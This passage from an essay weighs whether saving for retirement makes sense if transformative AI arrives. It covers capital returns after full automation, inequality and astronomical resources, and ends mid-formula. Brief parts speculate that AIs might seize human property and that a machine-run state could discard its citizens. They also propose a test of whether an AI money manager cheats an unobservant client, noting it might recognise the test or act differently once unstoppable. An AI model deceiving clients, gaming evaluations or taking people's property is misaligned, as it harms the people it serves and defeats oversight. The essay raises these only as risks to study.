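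Alexander adds that most people on the shoreline would be fine. Some people likely to become extremely rich from AI have promised to give money away, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has pledged 10% of his wealth. Alexander jokes that if Amodei ended up with galaxies, the worst case for his readers would be owning a terraformed moon in one of them.

*Open Thread 415* calculates that if the economy grows 100 times larger, about the scale of the Industrial Revolution, $25,000 in shares becomes $2.5 million. Someone who saved nothing could still live as well as today if charities and governments redistributed 1% of all wealth. If the economy grows a million times larger, 0.0001% would be enough. Americans already redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government.

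The calculation assumes that shares grow as fast as the economy, that the things people need don't become more expensive, and that the future rich will be willing to give. The 25% comes from a government that still depends on its citizens. A small group with superintelligent machines might not depend on other people, and those with no power to demand even 1% could end up with nothing. Alexander's critics also doubt that generosity towards distant strangers would survive the cultural upheaval that superintelligence is likely to bring.

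Alexander's practical conclusion is quite different from Musk's. He thinks people should have enough capital to last through the transition, because those who lose their jobs early "may have a very bad time" before growth reaches them. He considers it a waste of effort to turn a six-figure fortune into an eight-figure one, which he thinks would bring its owner little more than pride.

### What the argument looks like in numbers

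Even if the range of scenarios between the two extremes is narrow, savings could do so much good there that this range outweighs both extremes. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this, using logarithmic utility (θ = 1) and no impatience.

| Outcome | Probability | Savings | Consumption | Contribution to V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 20% | no use to anyone | none | 0 |
| Abundance | 50% | 20 times larger | 100 times larger | 0.5 × 20/100 = 0.1 |
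| Intermediate | 30% | 20 times larger | unchanged | 0.3 × 20 × 1 = 6 |

V is 6.1, so saving is far better than spending now, and about 98% of that value comes from the intermediate outcome. A saver with these beliefs should still save, even though she should agree that her savings will probably be worth little. V depends little on how useless money is in the abundant outcome. At θ = 2, that outcome contributes 0.001 instead of 0.1, and V is still 6.

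In this example's intermediate outcome, the owners of capital do very well but the saver's other income doesn't rise. If extinction stays at 20% and abundance takes whatever probability the intermediate outcome loses, V remains above 1 until the intermediate outcome falls to about 4%. So the intermediate outcome, Alexander's shoreline, would have to be very unlikely for saving to be a mistake, at least if savings are safe and grow twentyfold.

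Doubts about whether savings would survive and grow support the argument much more strongly. Suppose the saver has a 90% chance of losing everything in the intermediate outcome, through confiscation or otherwise. Her average R in that outcome falls from 20 to 2, so the outcome contributes 0.6 to V, and V is 0.7. If her savings are instead safe but don't grow in any outcome, abundance contributes 0.005 and the intermediate outcome 0.3, so V is about 0.3.

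With the other numbers as in the table, V falls below 1 once the chance of loss exceeds 85%. With no risk of loss, V reaches 1 if savings grow about 3.3 times, which takes a return of roughly 4% a year after inflation for thirty years. Less pessimistic assumptions about growth and loss can also bring V below 1 when combined. For example, fivefold growth and a 50% chance of loss in the intermediate outcome give a V of about 0.8.

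So the view that savings will be worth little needs support from claims about returns and property rights in the middle outcomes. Most of Kokotajlo's reasons for a low R would apply there, so they provide some support. Musk's argument and Adler's worry are only about the extreme outcomes.

Another reply to the pessimists is that people should plan for the futures in which their savings matter, and mostly ignore those in which everyone dies soon. This is nearly right when V is large. Without the 20% chance of extinction, V in the example would be 7.6 instead of 6.1, and the saver would save either way. But she can't ignore extinction altogether, because money she spends today benefits her in every future, including those in which humanity dies out. If V were 1.1 without extinction, a 20% risk of it would reduce V to 0.88, and she should spend.

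### What would still be scarce

Some things people want might remain scarce even in a very rich world. The most important of these for retirement is human care. In a Bloomberg column republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026), the economist Allison Schrager doubts that even the best robot nurse will replace human company in old age. She expects carers' wages to rise if AI transforms the rest of the economy.

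This would keep money useful, but saving would buy more care than spending now only if savings grew faster than carers' wages. Suppose a carer charges $30 an hour, so $9,000 pays for 300 hours today. If the $9,000 grows twentyfold to $180,000 and the carer's pay rises a hundredfold to $3,000 an hour, the savings buy only 60 hours. If her pay stays at $30, they buy 6,000 hours. Pay might even fall, because people who had lost other jobs would compete for the remaining caring work.

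The same is true of land and status. AI can't make more houses with the best view of a particular bay or put everyone in the richest 1%. If everyone's savings grow twentyfold, the price of the view will probably rise about as much, and each saver will be able to afford the same share of it as before. Someone who had spent everything couldn't bid, which is a real loss if she cares about the view. But if a saved unit buys only as much later as it would now, R × w = 1, and if abundance had all of the 80% probability left after extinction, V would be 0.8. Scarcity of this kind makes savings worth much more than they would be in a perfect post-scarcity world, but not enough, by itself, to make saving the better choice.

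Alexander admits that permanent inequality could upset people even if everyone were rich, since a neighbour might forever own a moon 20% bigger than theirs. But he points out that people such as Malala Yousafzai and Dolly Parton have a kind of status that doesn't come mainly from wealth. Someone who wants to be remembered might do better to use her money and time now, while the outcome is still open.

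### Losing a wage before abundance arrives

A worker might also lose her job years before the economy becomes rich enough for it not to matter. Pueyo, in *When AI Takes Our Jobs*, compares this to what happened to the Luddites, English textile workers who destroyed machines in the early nineteenth century. He argues that they were right to fear automation, because they never regained their livelihoods and the benefits went mostly to their descendants. He expects AI to destroy jobs faster than earlier machines did and to create fewer new ones. Khosla, who is optimistic about abundance, has also warned of five years of cost cutting followed by a decade of falling prices.

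In such a period, savings could be very valuable even if they had not grown. If a worker's consumption falls to a quarter of its present level, an extra unit is worth 4 times as much to her at θ = 1 and 16 times as much at θ = 2. If the chance of such a fall is 25% at θ = 1, or about 6% at θ = 2, saving one unit with no investment return is as good as spending it now. This calculation ignores any benefit from the savings in other futures, and it holds even if great abundance is certain to follow.

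The form the savings take matters. A forty-year-old who loses her job in 2032 would have little use for money she can't withdraw until she is sixty. Shares in AI companies might rise just as AI replaces her, but they could collapse if the technology falls short of expectations. Schrager describes a future in which the new data centres never pay off and the stock market takes years to recover.

Many households have almost no emergency savings. In a Federal Reserve survey that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites, 55% of American adults had set aside enough for three months of expenses, and fewer than half could cover a bill of $2,000 or more from savings. For people without such savings, the first few thousand dollars would do more good than any later ones, and Alexander's $25,000 is already a lot of money.

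### Three kinds of saver

The argument from the two extremes is weakest for a worker near retirement. She will spend much of her money in the next twenty years, probably before artificial general intelligence arrives if the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert is right. Money Talks News' *Elon Musk Says Saving for the Distant Future Is ‘Pointless’* gives some figures for the United States. The average retired worker received $2,071 a month from Social Security, the state pension, at the end of 2025. The trustees expect the pension's reserve fund to run out in late 2032, leaving money for only 78% of benefits, or about $1,600 a month at the 2025 level. Someone turning 65 today has an almost 70% chance of needing long-term care, and Medicare, public health insurance for older Americans, doesn't pay for help with washing and dressing.

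She would also find it very hard to recover if she spent everything and abundance didn't arrive, because she might be too old to earn the money again. If she saves and it does arrive, she has given up some holidays. Olivia Mitchell, who studies pensions at the Wharton School, calls Musk's advice risky and potentially damaging for this kind of reason, according to the Pension Research Council's *Why Optimism Isn’t a Retirement Strategy* (2026).

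The case for saving less is stronger for a worker in her twenties. Her pension would pay out in the 2060s or later, when superintelligence is much more likely to have arrived, and she can change her plans every year as the evidence improves. One simple rule is to estimate the probability that transformative AI will not have arrived by retirement, and save that percentage of the usual amount. If she thinks there is a 40% chance that it won't have arrived by then, she would save $4,000 a year instead of $10,000.

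The rule probably cuts too much. Suppose that savings are useless after transformative AI and are her only income in old age without it, and that they earn nothing after inflation. Let q be the probability that she will need them. She does best when

savings / present spending = q^(1/θ).

If she were certain to need the savings, she would divide her money equally between the present and old age. With q = 0.4, she should save 57% as much at θ = 1 and 77% as much at θ = 2, compared with 40% under the simple rule. These figures are higher because saving less makes her poorer in the futures where she depends on her savings, so each extra dollar is worth more to her there. A reply in *Rational retirement plans*, an online discussion, reaches a similar conclusion without the mathematics, arguing that expecting AI soon is a reason to save less, but probably not to save nothing, because reaching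 old age without savings is so bad.

A guaranteed state pension would lower these percentages, and any chance that savings keep their value after transformative AI would raise them. The young worker also has more to lose than the older one if AI replaces human labour, because nearly all her wealth is wages she hasn't earned yet. She therefore has good reason to keep some of her savings where she can withdraw them before retirement.

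The argument is strongest for a wealthy investor. The V of 6.1 assumed a person whose consumption stays the same in the intermediate outcome, which makes her first saved dollars extremely useful. If an investor lives entirely on her portfolio and it grows twentyfold, her consumption does too. At θ = 1, w is then 1/20 and the intermediate outcome contributes 0.3 × 20/20 = 0.3 instead of 6. Adding 0.1 for abundance gives a V of 0.4. At θ = 2, V is less than 0.02. She should therefore spend or give away more now, even if she has the same beliefs about the future as the worker who should save.

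Fortune (2026) reported that when Diamandis asked Musk whether money was starting to have less value just as he became a multi-trillionaire, Musk answered "Yeah, pretty much". This is surely true of his own consumption, but it would be true without superintelligence, and his case is too extreme to help a worker with $2,000 in the bank decide whether to save. Even very rich people have a reason to keep saving if they hope to buy centuries of extra life or influence over what happens to other galaxies, because the last billion could matter almost as much as the first for those purposes.

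## The view that capital will keep earning after full automation

Some economists expect the owners of capital to keep earning high returns once machines can do all the work, while wages shrink to a small part of all income. By capital they mean everything productive apart from labour, such as factories, computers and robots. People own it mostly through shares, bonds and houses. These economists expect it to become ordinary for savings to grow twentyfold. Growth that large can make savings worth keeping even when there is only a small chance that anyone will need them.

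The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known case for this view in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). They start from Thomas Piketty's 2013 claim that wealth keeps concentrating from one generation to the next unless government redistribution, a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts the process. They think this has not been true in the past but probably will be in the future.

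### Why more capital has meant lower returns

If firms add machines faster than they add workers, each new machine contributes less than the one before, just as a carpenter gains a lot from a first hammer and very little from a third. The return on capital falls, and wages rise because employers compete for people to run the machines. Anyone who accumulates capital therefore slightly lowers the returns of other capital owners.

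How far returns fall determines who benefits. Capital and labour are gross complements, with an elasticity of substitution below 1, if returns fall so fast that the owners' share of all income shrinks as they accumulate capital. They are gross substitutes, with an elasticity above 1, if returns fall slowly enough for that share to grow. An elasticity of 2 would mean that firms use about 20% more equipment per worker when wages rise 10% relative to the cost of equipment.

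The table compares two invented economies that start out identical and have a fixed number of workers. In the first, the elasticity is 0.5 and output per worker is 8K/(1 + K), where K is capital per worker. In the second, the elasticity is 2 and output per worker is (1 + √K)², a formula Trammell uses in an essay on automation and wages.

| Capital per worker | Complements: return | Complements: wage | Complements: capital's share | Substitutes: return | Substitutes: wage | Substitutes: capital's share |
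|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.0 | 50% | 2.00 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.32 | 5.1 | 20% | 1.50 | 3.0 | 67% |
| 100 | 0.0008 | 7.8 | 1% | 1.10 | 11.0 | 91% |

If capital and labor are complements, output per worker can never exceed 8, and the hundredth machine adds almost nothing. The return never drops below 1 if they are substitutes, so output grows without limit as machines are added.

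Wages also rise in the second economy, and by more than in the first, although labour's share of income falls to 9%. So a collapsing labour share doesn't prove that workers will be poor. But Trammell also describes an economy where workers do become poor. In that economy, capital can produce A per unit alone or be used alongside people, and owners move it to wherever it earns more. As A rises, they take capital away from the workers. If capital and labour have equal weight in the sector that employs people, the wage is B/(4A), where B is the productivity of labour. A tenfold rise in A then cuts wages by 90% unless B rises too. Savings matter far more to a worker in that economy than to one whose pay is rising.

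There is good evidence that capital and labour have been complements so far. Trammell and Patel cite a review by Knoblach and colleagues of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital doesn't easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Inventors also work mainly on saving labour. If robots could do the same work as people, and an economy had a thousand robots and a hundred workers, a 1% improvement to the robots would be worth ten times as much as a 1% improvement to the workers, so inventors would concentrate on the robots. Finally, if capital could already expand output by itself, each advance in technology could permanently raise the growth rate, but growth in the richest countries has been roughly steady for centuries.

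Piketty's main evidence to the contrary comes from Britain and France in the mid-twentieth century, when capital was scarcer relative to output and its share of income fell instead of rising. Trammell and Patel suggest other causes for the fall, including unusually heavy regulation of capital at the time. Even if they are right, the historical estimates come from a time when machines needed people to run them, so they may not apply after full automation.

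### When software replaces human thought

Growiec and Prettner use a model, which Growiec developed with other co-authors, that shows exactly where the old limit disappears. Output Y depends on hardware X and software S:

Y = F(X, S), with X = F₁(K, L) and S = F₂(H, Ψ).

Hardware performs physical actions and consists of machines and computers (K) and human physical labour (L). Software is the information that directs those actions, and it comes from human thought (H) and digital software (Ψ). Hardware and software are complements, since neither a lathe nor its instructions can produce anything alone.

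Growiec and Prettner leave out physical labour and write human thought as AhN, which is technology times skill times population. Digital software is AψχK, where ψ is the efficiency of the algorithms and χK is the amount of computing power. While some of the thinking still requires people, output is approximately

Y ≈ F(αK, γAhN),

where α and γ are constants. Owners can pile up K, but they can't pile up people in the same way, so output grows in the long run only if technology makes people more productive.

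If digital software can do all the thinking, human and digital thought simply add up:

Y = F(αK, A(hN + ψχK)).

As capital accumulates, hN becomes negligible beside ψχK, and both inputs to F are then multiples of K. Doubling K doubles them both, which doubles output. K therefore comes out as a common factor:

Y ≈ αK × F(1, Aψχ/α) ≈ αa_K K.

The last step holds because, as A rises, software stops being the scarce input and F(1, Aψχ/α) approaches a constant, a_K. Each unit of capital then produces αa_K a year however much capital there already is, because each new computer also supplies the labor needed to use it. After subtracting depreciation δ, the owner earns αa_K − δ. Growiec and Prettner add that capital can drive growth by itself even if machines are imperfect substitutes for people. The elasticity of substitution has to be above 1, and how far above depends on the rest of the model.

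### Thrift and the concentration of wealth

Suppose that full automation lets everyone earn 20% a year on their capital. Two owners start with $1 million each. One saves 90% of her income and the other saves 50% of his, so with continuous compounding their fortunes grow at 18% and 10% a year. At first she spends $20,000 a year and he spends $100,000. After about twenty years they spend the same amount. After fifty years she is exp(0.08 × 50), or about 55, times as rich as he is, and she spends about eleven times as much.

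Neither is necessarily making a mistake. At θ = 1, the Ramsey equation sets the 20% return equal to consumption growth plus ρ + h. Her saving rate is therefore consistent with a combined ρ + h of 2%, and his with 10%, and V is exactly 1 for both. High returns make patient people much richer than impatient ones, but they aren't evidence that either is saving too little.

Actual owners would start out unequal. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. For the United States, Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The richest 1% of households own 54% of those shares, and the poorer half own 1%. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to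 about 0.75.

Trammell and Patel expect inequality to rise further, because about half of poorer Americans' wealth is housing, and an ordinary house in Kansas City contributes nothing to making robots. They suggest that the Gini coefficient for income would settle at around 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

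The rich may also earn more on each dollar. They can pay for better advice and invest in private companies, whose share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. An advantage of two percentage points a year, fully reinvested, makes one fortune 2.7 times as large after fifty years as another that started at the same size. Poor countries would also lose ground. They have grown fast by equipping underused workers with foreign machines, which would no longer help once the machines didn't need workers.

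### When labour no longer gives people leverage

Another argument for holding capital is about power more than returns. Even a very rich economy is finite, so something has to determine who gets what. As long as many separate parties trade, they will probably use prices, because prices reflect what others want and what is scarce.

Money might also buy more than it does now. A billionaire who wants a breakthrough in rocketry has to find the right engineers and persuade them to work for her, and many of the best would rather pursue their own ideas. Once somebody has found a good AI engineer, anyone with enough computers can run a thousand copies, and an investment fund could start hundreds of companies without human founders.

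Most people have only their labour to bargain with, and they would lose that leverage after full automation. Since the industrial revolution, governments have had practical reasons to look after their citizens, because a strong state needed skilled workers and willing soldiers, who could also strike or mutiny. A government with automated factories and an automated army would not need them. It could still pay everyone a basic income, but people who depended on that income would have little recourse if the government stopped paying. Wealth could also determine who controls the AI workers, as in Maresca's model, where households save to get a larger share of the income from AI labour.

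Someone who wants influence cares about her share of the world's wealth, so diminishing returns to comfort are irrelevant to her. A person with $1 million today owns about two billionths of that wealth. If her fortune grows at 18% a year while the total grows at 15%, both compounded continuously, her share rises 4.5 times in fifty years. Trammell and Patel's most extreme advice to people with such aims is to start early, take unusual risks, save almost everything, and prevent heirs from spending the money.

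However, if the argument is right and governments protect people only because they need them, small savers can't count on the government to protect their shares. A pensioner with $50,000 in shares has no more power over an automated army than her neighbour with none.

### Human services and falling machine prices

Even if machines could make everything, people might prefer to spend their money on work done by other people. Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, discussed this possibility with Trammell on Patel's podcast in June 2026. In what he calls the relational sector, customers pay partly because a person is involved. The sector includes dancers, but also a doctor who still delivers diagnoses herself when her paperwork and tests are fully automated.

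Imas described an experiment in which people paid real money for art prints. They valued a print made by a person much more than one made by AI when only one copy existed. When there were 500 copies, they offered much less for the human print, while the price of the AI print stayed the same. He thinks buyers of the single print felt a connection with the artist. The result fits his theory, but art is an easy case for it, and nobody has collected comparable data on accountants or bus drivers.

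Trammell replies that a rich society invents new things to buy. A Mongolian economist in 1400 might have predicted that people with enough horses, yurts and yogurt would spend all their extra money on singers. Their descendants bought cars and computers instead, and the share spent on singers is still negligible. Trammell expects new goods to absorb the extra spending after full automation too, though he accepts that they might not.

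The disagreement matters to investors because a high physical return may not let them buy more of what they want. Suppose one robot can become 100 within a year by copying itself, an interest rate of roughly 10,000% measured in robots. If the price of a robot falls by 99% relative to ballet tickets over the same year, the owner can't buy any more tickets than before. R in the formula for V therefore has to measure the return in goods the saver will want to buy, and for a saver who wants ballet tickets, R in this example is 1.

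A few insatiable investors would be enough to keep the price of robots up. People who always want another data centre, or hope to settle other solar systems, will save more than people whose wants are limited. In the long run they will therefore own most of the wealth, and nearly all of their spending will go on machines. Imas objects that very rich people have usually wanted admiration and built libraries to get it. Trammell thinks great fortunes dissipated mostly because heirs or foundations spent them, which might stop if their owners no longer died. If he is right, the insatiable investors' demand for machines also helps an ordinary saver, because it keeps up the value of capital that she can sell to pay for a human nurse.

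### Owning the right capital

The return on capital as a whole can be high while assets bought before full automation do badly. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) emphasises one cause, obsolescence. The rapid progress that lets machines replace people also makes last year's machines nearly worthless.

A buyer who wants to earn 5% on a $100,000 robot needs it to bring in $45,000 in its first year if it loses 10% of its value a year to wear and another 30% to better models. If she expected better models to take only 10% and agreed to a rent of $25,000, she loses $15,000, because the robot's value falls by $40,000. Trammell and Patel themselves cite an estimate that the processors used for AI lose 30% of their value a year, so the example isn't extreme.

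Albrecht also doubts that capital will ever receive all income. That would happen only if labour became entirely worthless or the return on capital stayed forever above what savers require, however much capital they accumulated. In Growiec and Prettner's notation the second condition is roughly αa_K − δ > ρ, and fast progress may raise δ along with a_K. The condition could also eventually fail because of a shortage of land or energy. Albrecht thinks it possible that capital's share will rise to 60% or 70% and stop. This is a good objection to the claim that inequality must grow without limit, but it matters less to a forty-year-old with a pension, who needs decent returns for fifty years and would hardly notice whether capital's share was 70% or 100%.

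Shareholders also lose when whole companies become obsolete. Much of the growth each year comes from young firms that take customers from old ones, and most investors can't buy shares while those firms are still private. The inventors of a technology don't usually collect most of the gains either. Railways benefited the people who bought and sold goods along the line more than they benefited the railways' owners. Jan Kulveit, a researcher who studies how people could gradually lose control to AI, goes further in a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay. He expects rapid change to create forms of capital that outsiders can't value. AIs would be better informed than any human investor, and he expects the human share to fall close to zero.

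Trammell is less worried about investors' access to private companies. On the podcast with Patel, he said that private companies, excluding tiny ones, still make up well under 20% of the total value of American companies, and that AI might make it cheaper to go public. A fund that owns a little of everything would then capture much of the growth, though this wouldn't help people whose only asset is a house.

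The price of shares could fall when full automation arrives, even if dividends rise. Consider a share that pays $5 a year indefinitely and costs $100 when interest rates are 5%. If the dividend doubles to $10 and interest rates jump to 20%, the share is worth $50. Anyone who has to sell that year loses half her money, but someone who can reinvest at 20% will, within six years, have more than 5% growth would have given her. A retired person may therefore need some safer assets even if she is certain that capital will do well in the end.

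### Taxes and transfers

Trammell and Patel recommend a steep worldwide tax on capital, with higher rates on larger fortunes, to keep inequality from spiraling. A flat tax would only slow the divergence. If governments took half of all returns in the earlier example, the two fortunes would grow at 9% and 5% a year, and the thrifty owner would still be more than seven times as rich as the other after fifty years.

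They think a democracy could redistribute more easily after full automation, because it would no longer have to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work. But investors could also move their capital more easily. If an owner has equal amounts in two countries and one raises its tax, she can put all her new investment in the other. She would have twice as much there as in the first country after around a decade at a 5% return, or within a year at 100%. Albrecht objects to imposing the tax early because fewer machines mean lower wages while machines still make workers more productive.

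Redistribution affects savers through both R and w, and if generous it would make even untaxed small savings much less important. Suppose that a government taxes fortunes above $10 million and pays everyone enough to consume ten times as much as today. A worker whose $50,000 has grown to $1 million owes no tax, so her R is still 20. With θ = 1, however, an extra unit is worth at most a tenth as much to her, so R × w is at most 2 instead of 20. The owner of a large fortune pays the tax, so he has a lower R as well as a lower w.

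### Would ownership survive superintelligence?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but in *Dos Capital* he disputes the premises they leave unstated. For the conclusion to hold, he says, people have to survive, remain the main owners of capital, and make sensible decisions about investments that machines understand far better than they do. Above all, everyone, including the machines, has to respect human property claims indefinitely, even when the property is a galaxy. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares such claims to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea.

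The hardware–software model strengthens this objection. Growiec and Prettner argue that slow human decisions limit growth, so output becomes proportional to capital only after machines have taken over those decisions too. Owners therefore earn the most in an economy they no longer run.

Owners may not need to run anything to keep earning. People who own index funds today don't run the companies they invest in, and the managers mostly pay them what they are owed. But those managers answer to courts staffed by humans, in countries whose governments still need people.

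Trammell and Patel hope that citizens could retain some power because even people the economy doesn't need might be able to do great damage, for instance with engineered viruses. Kulveit finds this unconvincing because viruses harm people much more than they harm a state that runs on machines, and because the state would have a reason to get rid of a population able to make such threats.

The human share of capital could also shrink without any theft. Suppose that the law lets AIs own capital and one of them saves its entire 20% return. Relative to the AI's fortune, the thrifty owner's, growing at 18%, would fall to 37% of its starting level in fifty years and to less than 0.01% in five hundred. She would still be 8,000 times richer after fifty years, so the relative decline would not matter if she had saved only for her own comfort. It would defeat her purpose if she had saved to have a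 say in the future.

Guive Assadi, who argues for giving AIs property rights, said on AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) that AIs might leave human property alone because taking it could disrupt capital markets in general. Unlike some similar proposals, this argument doesn't depend on people having useful skills. Zvi answers that AIs could take human property and still respect each other's. Majorities and rulers have often done this to groups that were wealthy but had no power.

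Assadi's argument is strongest if the AIs differ a lot among themselves, so that the weaker ones fear their own property would be taken next. If they all regard humans as a separate case, taking human property would not give them that fear. AIs might also see little point in disrupting their markets to seize a hundred-thousandth of the world's capital, but might well do it for half. Human property could therefore be safest once it is a tiny share of the total, which would again suit people who want comfort more than people who want influence.

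### What would count as evidence

How much weight a saver should put on ownership depends on her other income. For an investor who lives entirely on her portfolio, R × w is 1 at θ = 1 however fast her money grows, so V is the probability that she is alive and still owns it. Arguments about the rate of return don't help her much. But for a worker whose other income stays the same, if her savings grow twentyfold, a 5% chance of keeping them is enough to bring V to 1.

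Some of the economic claims can be tested fairly soon. On the podcast with Patel, Trammell said that owners of capital receive only about 50% of the income from making American computers and electronics, counting everyone who works further down the supply chain, and that this share has been very stable. If it rose towards 100%, machines would be close to reproducing themselves without human help. Forethought lists measuring self-replicating capital among the topics of its own interview with him. Rents for computing power are another indicator. Patel pointed out that the H100, an AI chip, costs more to rent than it did three years ago even though better chips now exist, which suggests that demand for computation is not running out. To find out whether demand for human services will last, researchers would have to measure how much more customers will pay for a person than for a machine in each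 kind of job.

Whether owners will keep their capital is harder to test in advance, because courts and governments still depend on people. The most relevant evidence would come from places where that dependence is already weak, such as countries whose governments are funded by oil and need taxpayers less. These range from Norway, which shares the money widely, to regimes that treat their citizens badly. Laws that put AI-held and human-held assets under the same rules would support Assadi's view, while separate rules would make it easier to seize one kind without affecting the other.

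Researchers could also let an AI manage money for a client who can't check its work, give it a profitable way to cheat her, and see whether it does. Honest behaviour would be only modest evidence that human owners could rely on such systems to look after their capital, since a more capable system might recognise the test or behave differently once nobody could switch it off. Repeated cheating would be a strong reason to doubt that they could.

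## The view that resources could produce value for billions of years

A rich saver who cares only about her own comfort eventually runs out of uses for money, but one who cares equally about everyone's welfare doesn't, because what she can't use herself could support someone else. If people's welfare also matters equally whenever they live, her resources could do most of their good long after her death. The smallest stars will burn for trillions of years, and on this view their energy has value for as long as someone can use it to live well.

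### Bostrom's estimate of the lives at stake

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. The supercluster has about 10^13 stars. He assumed that an advanced civilisation could use each star to power computers that perform 10^42 operations a second, and that a human brain performs about 10^17. Each star could then run 10^25 simulated people at once, and the whole supercluster 10^38. If each lives for a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster means 10^38 fewer lives, or roughly 10^29 fewer for each second of delay.

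Simulated people might not be conscious, so Bostrom's more cautious estimate for biological humans may be more useful. If ten billion of them could live around each star, every second of delay would still mean more than ten trillion fewer lives.

Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though these numbers seem to favor the fastest possible technological progress. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could hasten or delay settlement by decades at most. If the future would otherwise last a billion years, a 1% chance of losing all of it is as bad as losing ten million years for certain. A ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it made an existential catastrophe less likely by one in a hundred million.

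Bostrom thought this conclusion could survive some discounting of later welfare, but even a low rate removes most of the supercluster from the calculation. With a pure time preference, ρ, of 0.2% a year, a population 10^28 times today's counts for less than today's if it lives more than about 32,000 years from now. Nobody could reach another large galaxy by then, since even light takes 2.5 million years to get to Andromeda. A constant extinction hazard would reduce the expected value of the distant future in the same way.

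### How much of the universe is within reach

The supercluster is only a small part of what a civilisation could eventually settle. Space is expanding ever faster, so light that leaves the Earth today will never reach the most distant galaxies. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) calculates that this light can reach everything now within 16.5 billion light years, which it calls the affectable universe. This region contains about 20 billion galaxies and between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. Spacecraft would reach fewer because they are slower than light. At a tenth of the speed of light, they could travel only a tenth as far and so reach a thousandth of the volume.

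About three galaxies move out of reach every year, which is only one part in five billion of the total. A delay of a million years would put about 0.02% of the galaxies out of reach, 100 million years about 2%, and a billion years about 20%. In roughly 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, which gravity holds together, will still be within reach of one another.

Delay loses even less by Ord's figures than by Bostrom's. Ord estimates that it takes 50 million years to lose 1% of the affectable universe, whereas Bostrom also counted the starlight wasted in the meantime. However, stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light, while dropping matter into a black hole could release 5.7% of its mass as energy. A civilisation that could do this would find nearly all its fuel left when it arrived.

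In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how such an expansion might begin. Machines would take Mercury apart in about 31 years and build a swarm of solar collectors from it. The collectors would power the launch of probes, each carrying a 30-gram machine that can copy itself using materials it finds. Most of a probe's weight would be the rocket that slows it on arrival, and the fuel for that rocket would limit the probe's speed.

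| Launch speed | Rocket for slowing down | Galaxies within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | Nuclear fission | 116 million |
| 80% of light speed | Nuclear fusion | 762 million |
| 99% of light speed | Antimatter | 4.1 billion |

Sending probes to all these galaxies would take at most six hours of the sun's energy output, in the fusion case. If the self-copying machine weighed 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams, it would take up to 11,400 years of that output. The galaxy totals are lower than Ord's because Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies and assume the probes slow down as space expands.

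No one has built anything like these probes, and Armstrong and Sandberg consider their own assumptions about rocket efficiency and dust the most doubtful. If intergalactic space held ten times as many large dust particles as they assume, getting beyond the Local Group would be difficult. But the Milky Way alone has about 250 billion stars, so a future vastly larger than the present doesn't require travel between galaxies.

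### Why growth has to end

Resources on this scale could support people for a very long time, but they couldn't keep an economy growing at today's rate for even ten thousand years. In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, considers what would happen if the world economy continued to grow by a few percent a year. At 2%, it would double every 35 years, and after 8,200 years it would have grown by a factor of

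1.02^8200 ≈ 3 × 10^70.

The Milky Way has fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could leave it in that time. Each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. The economist Robin Hanson made the same argument assuming faster growth. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes his calculation that an economy doubling every fifteen years would grow by a factor of 10^200 in ten thousand years. Energy would run short much sooner. According to Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date*, energy use growing by 2% a year would match the combined output of all the stars in the Milky Way within 2,500 years.

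Settling other galaxies barely postpones the limit. Twenty billion galaxies hold about twenty billion times the resources of one, and 2% annual growth would use up that advantage in another 1,200 years. The speed of light also limits growth. If settlers spread out evenly at a constant speed, the volume they control grows with the cube of time, so its growth rate is 3/t. After a thousand years, this is only 0.3% a year.

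The same arithmetic applies to private fortunes. A fund that grew by 18% a year would be 10^70 times as large in under 1,000 years. High returns after full automation can therefore make a saver enormously rich for a while, but in the long run she can get richer only by owning a larger share of a total that has almost stopped growing.

Karnofsky's *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"* responds to some readers' objection that creativity might keep improving life without using more materials. They are right that economic output isn't measured in atoms, and a better song need not use more electricity than a worse one. But a given amount of matter and energy can perform only so much computation and be arranged in only finitely many ways, so this kind of improvement probably has a limit too. Sustaining 2% growth this way would require life to become twice as good every 35 years for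 thousands of years.

Resources could keep producing value long after economic growth stops. Suppose the economy grows by 2% a year for 350 years, reaches about 1,000 times its present size and then stays there for a billion years. It would produce about 50,000 times today's yearly output while growing and a trillion times today's yearly output afterwards, so nearly all the value would come after growth stopped.

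Even a steady flow would stop eventually. Krauss and Starkman (2000) conclude in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that eternal life is implausible in any universe, whatever its inhabitants do. A civilisation might still get more computation from its energy by waiting, because the minimum energy needed for a computation falls with the temperature and the universe is cooling (Sandberg, Armstrong and Cirkovic, 2017). By Ord's figures, a joule saved for 500 billion years could power a trillion times as much computation as a joule used today. He notes that other physicists have disputed the strategy, and that computers may never work at such low temperatures. If they did, R, the amount a saver has later for each unit saved, could be a trillion without any return on investment.

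### Proportional and bounded value

Whether these resources are worth having depends on whether value rises in proportion to them. On the proportional view, a thousand galaxies full of happy people are a thousand times as good as one. On the bounded view, each additional galaxy adds less than the one before, and the total can never exceed some ceiling. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, expresses the bounded view as

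V(o) = f(Σ vᵢ(o)),

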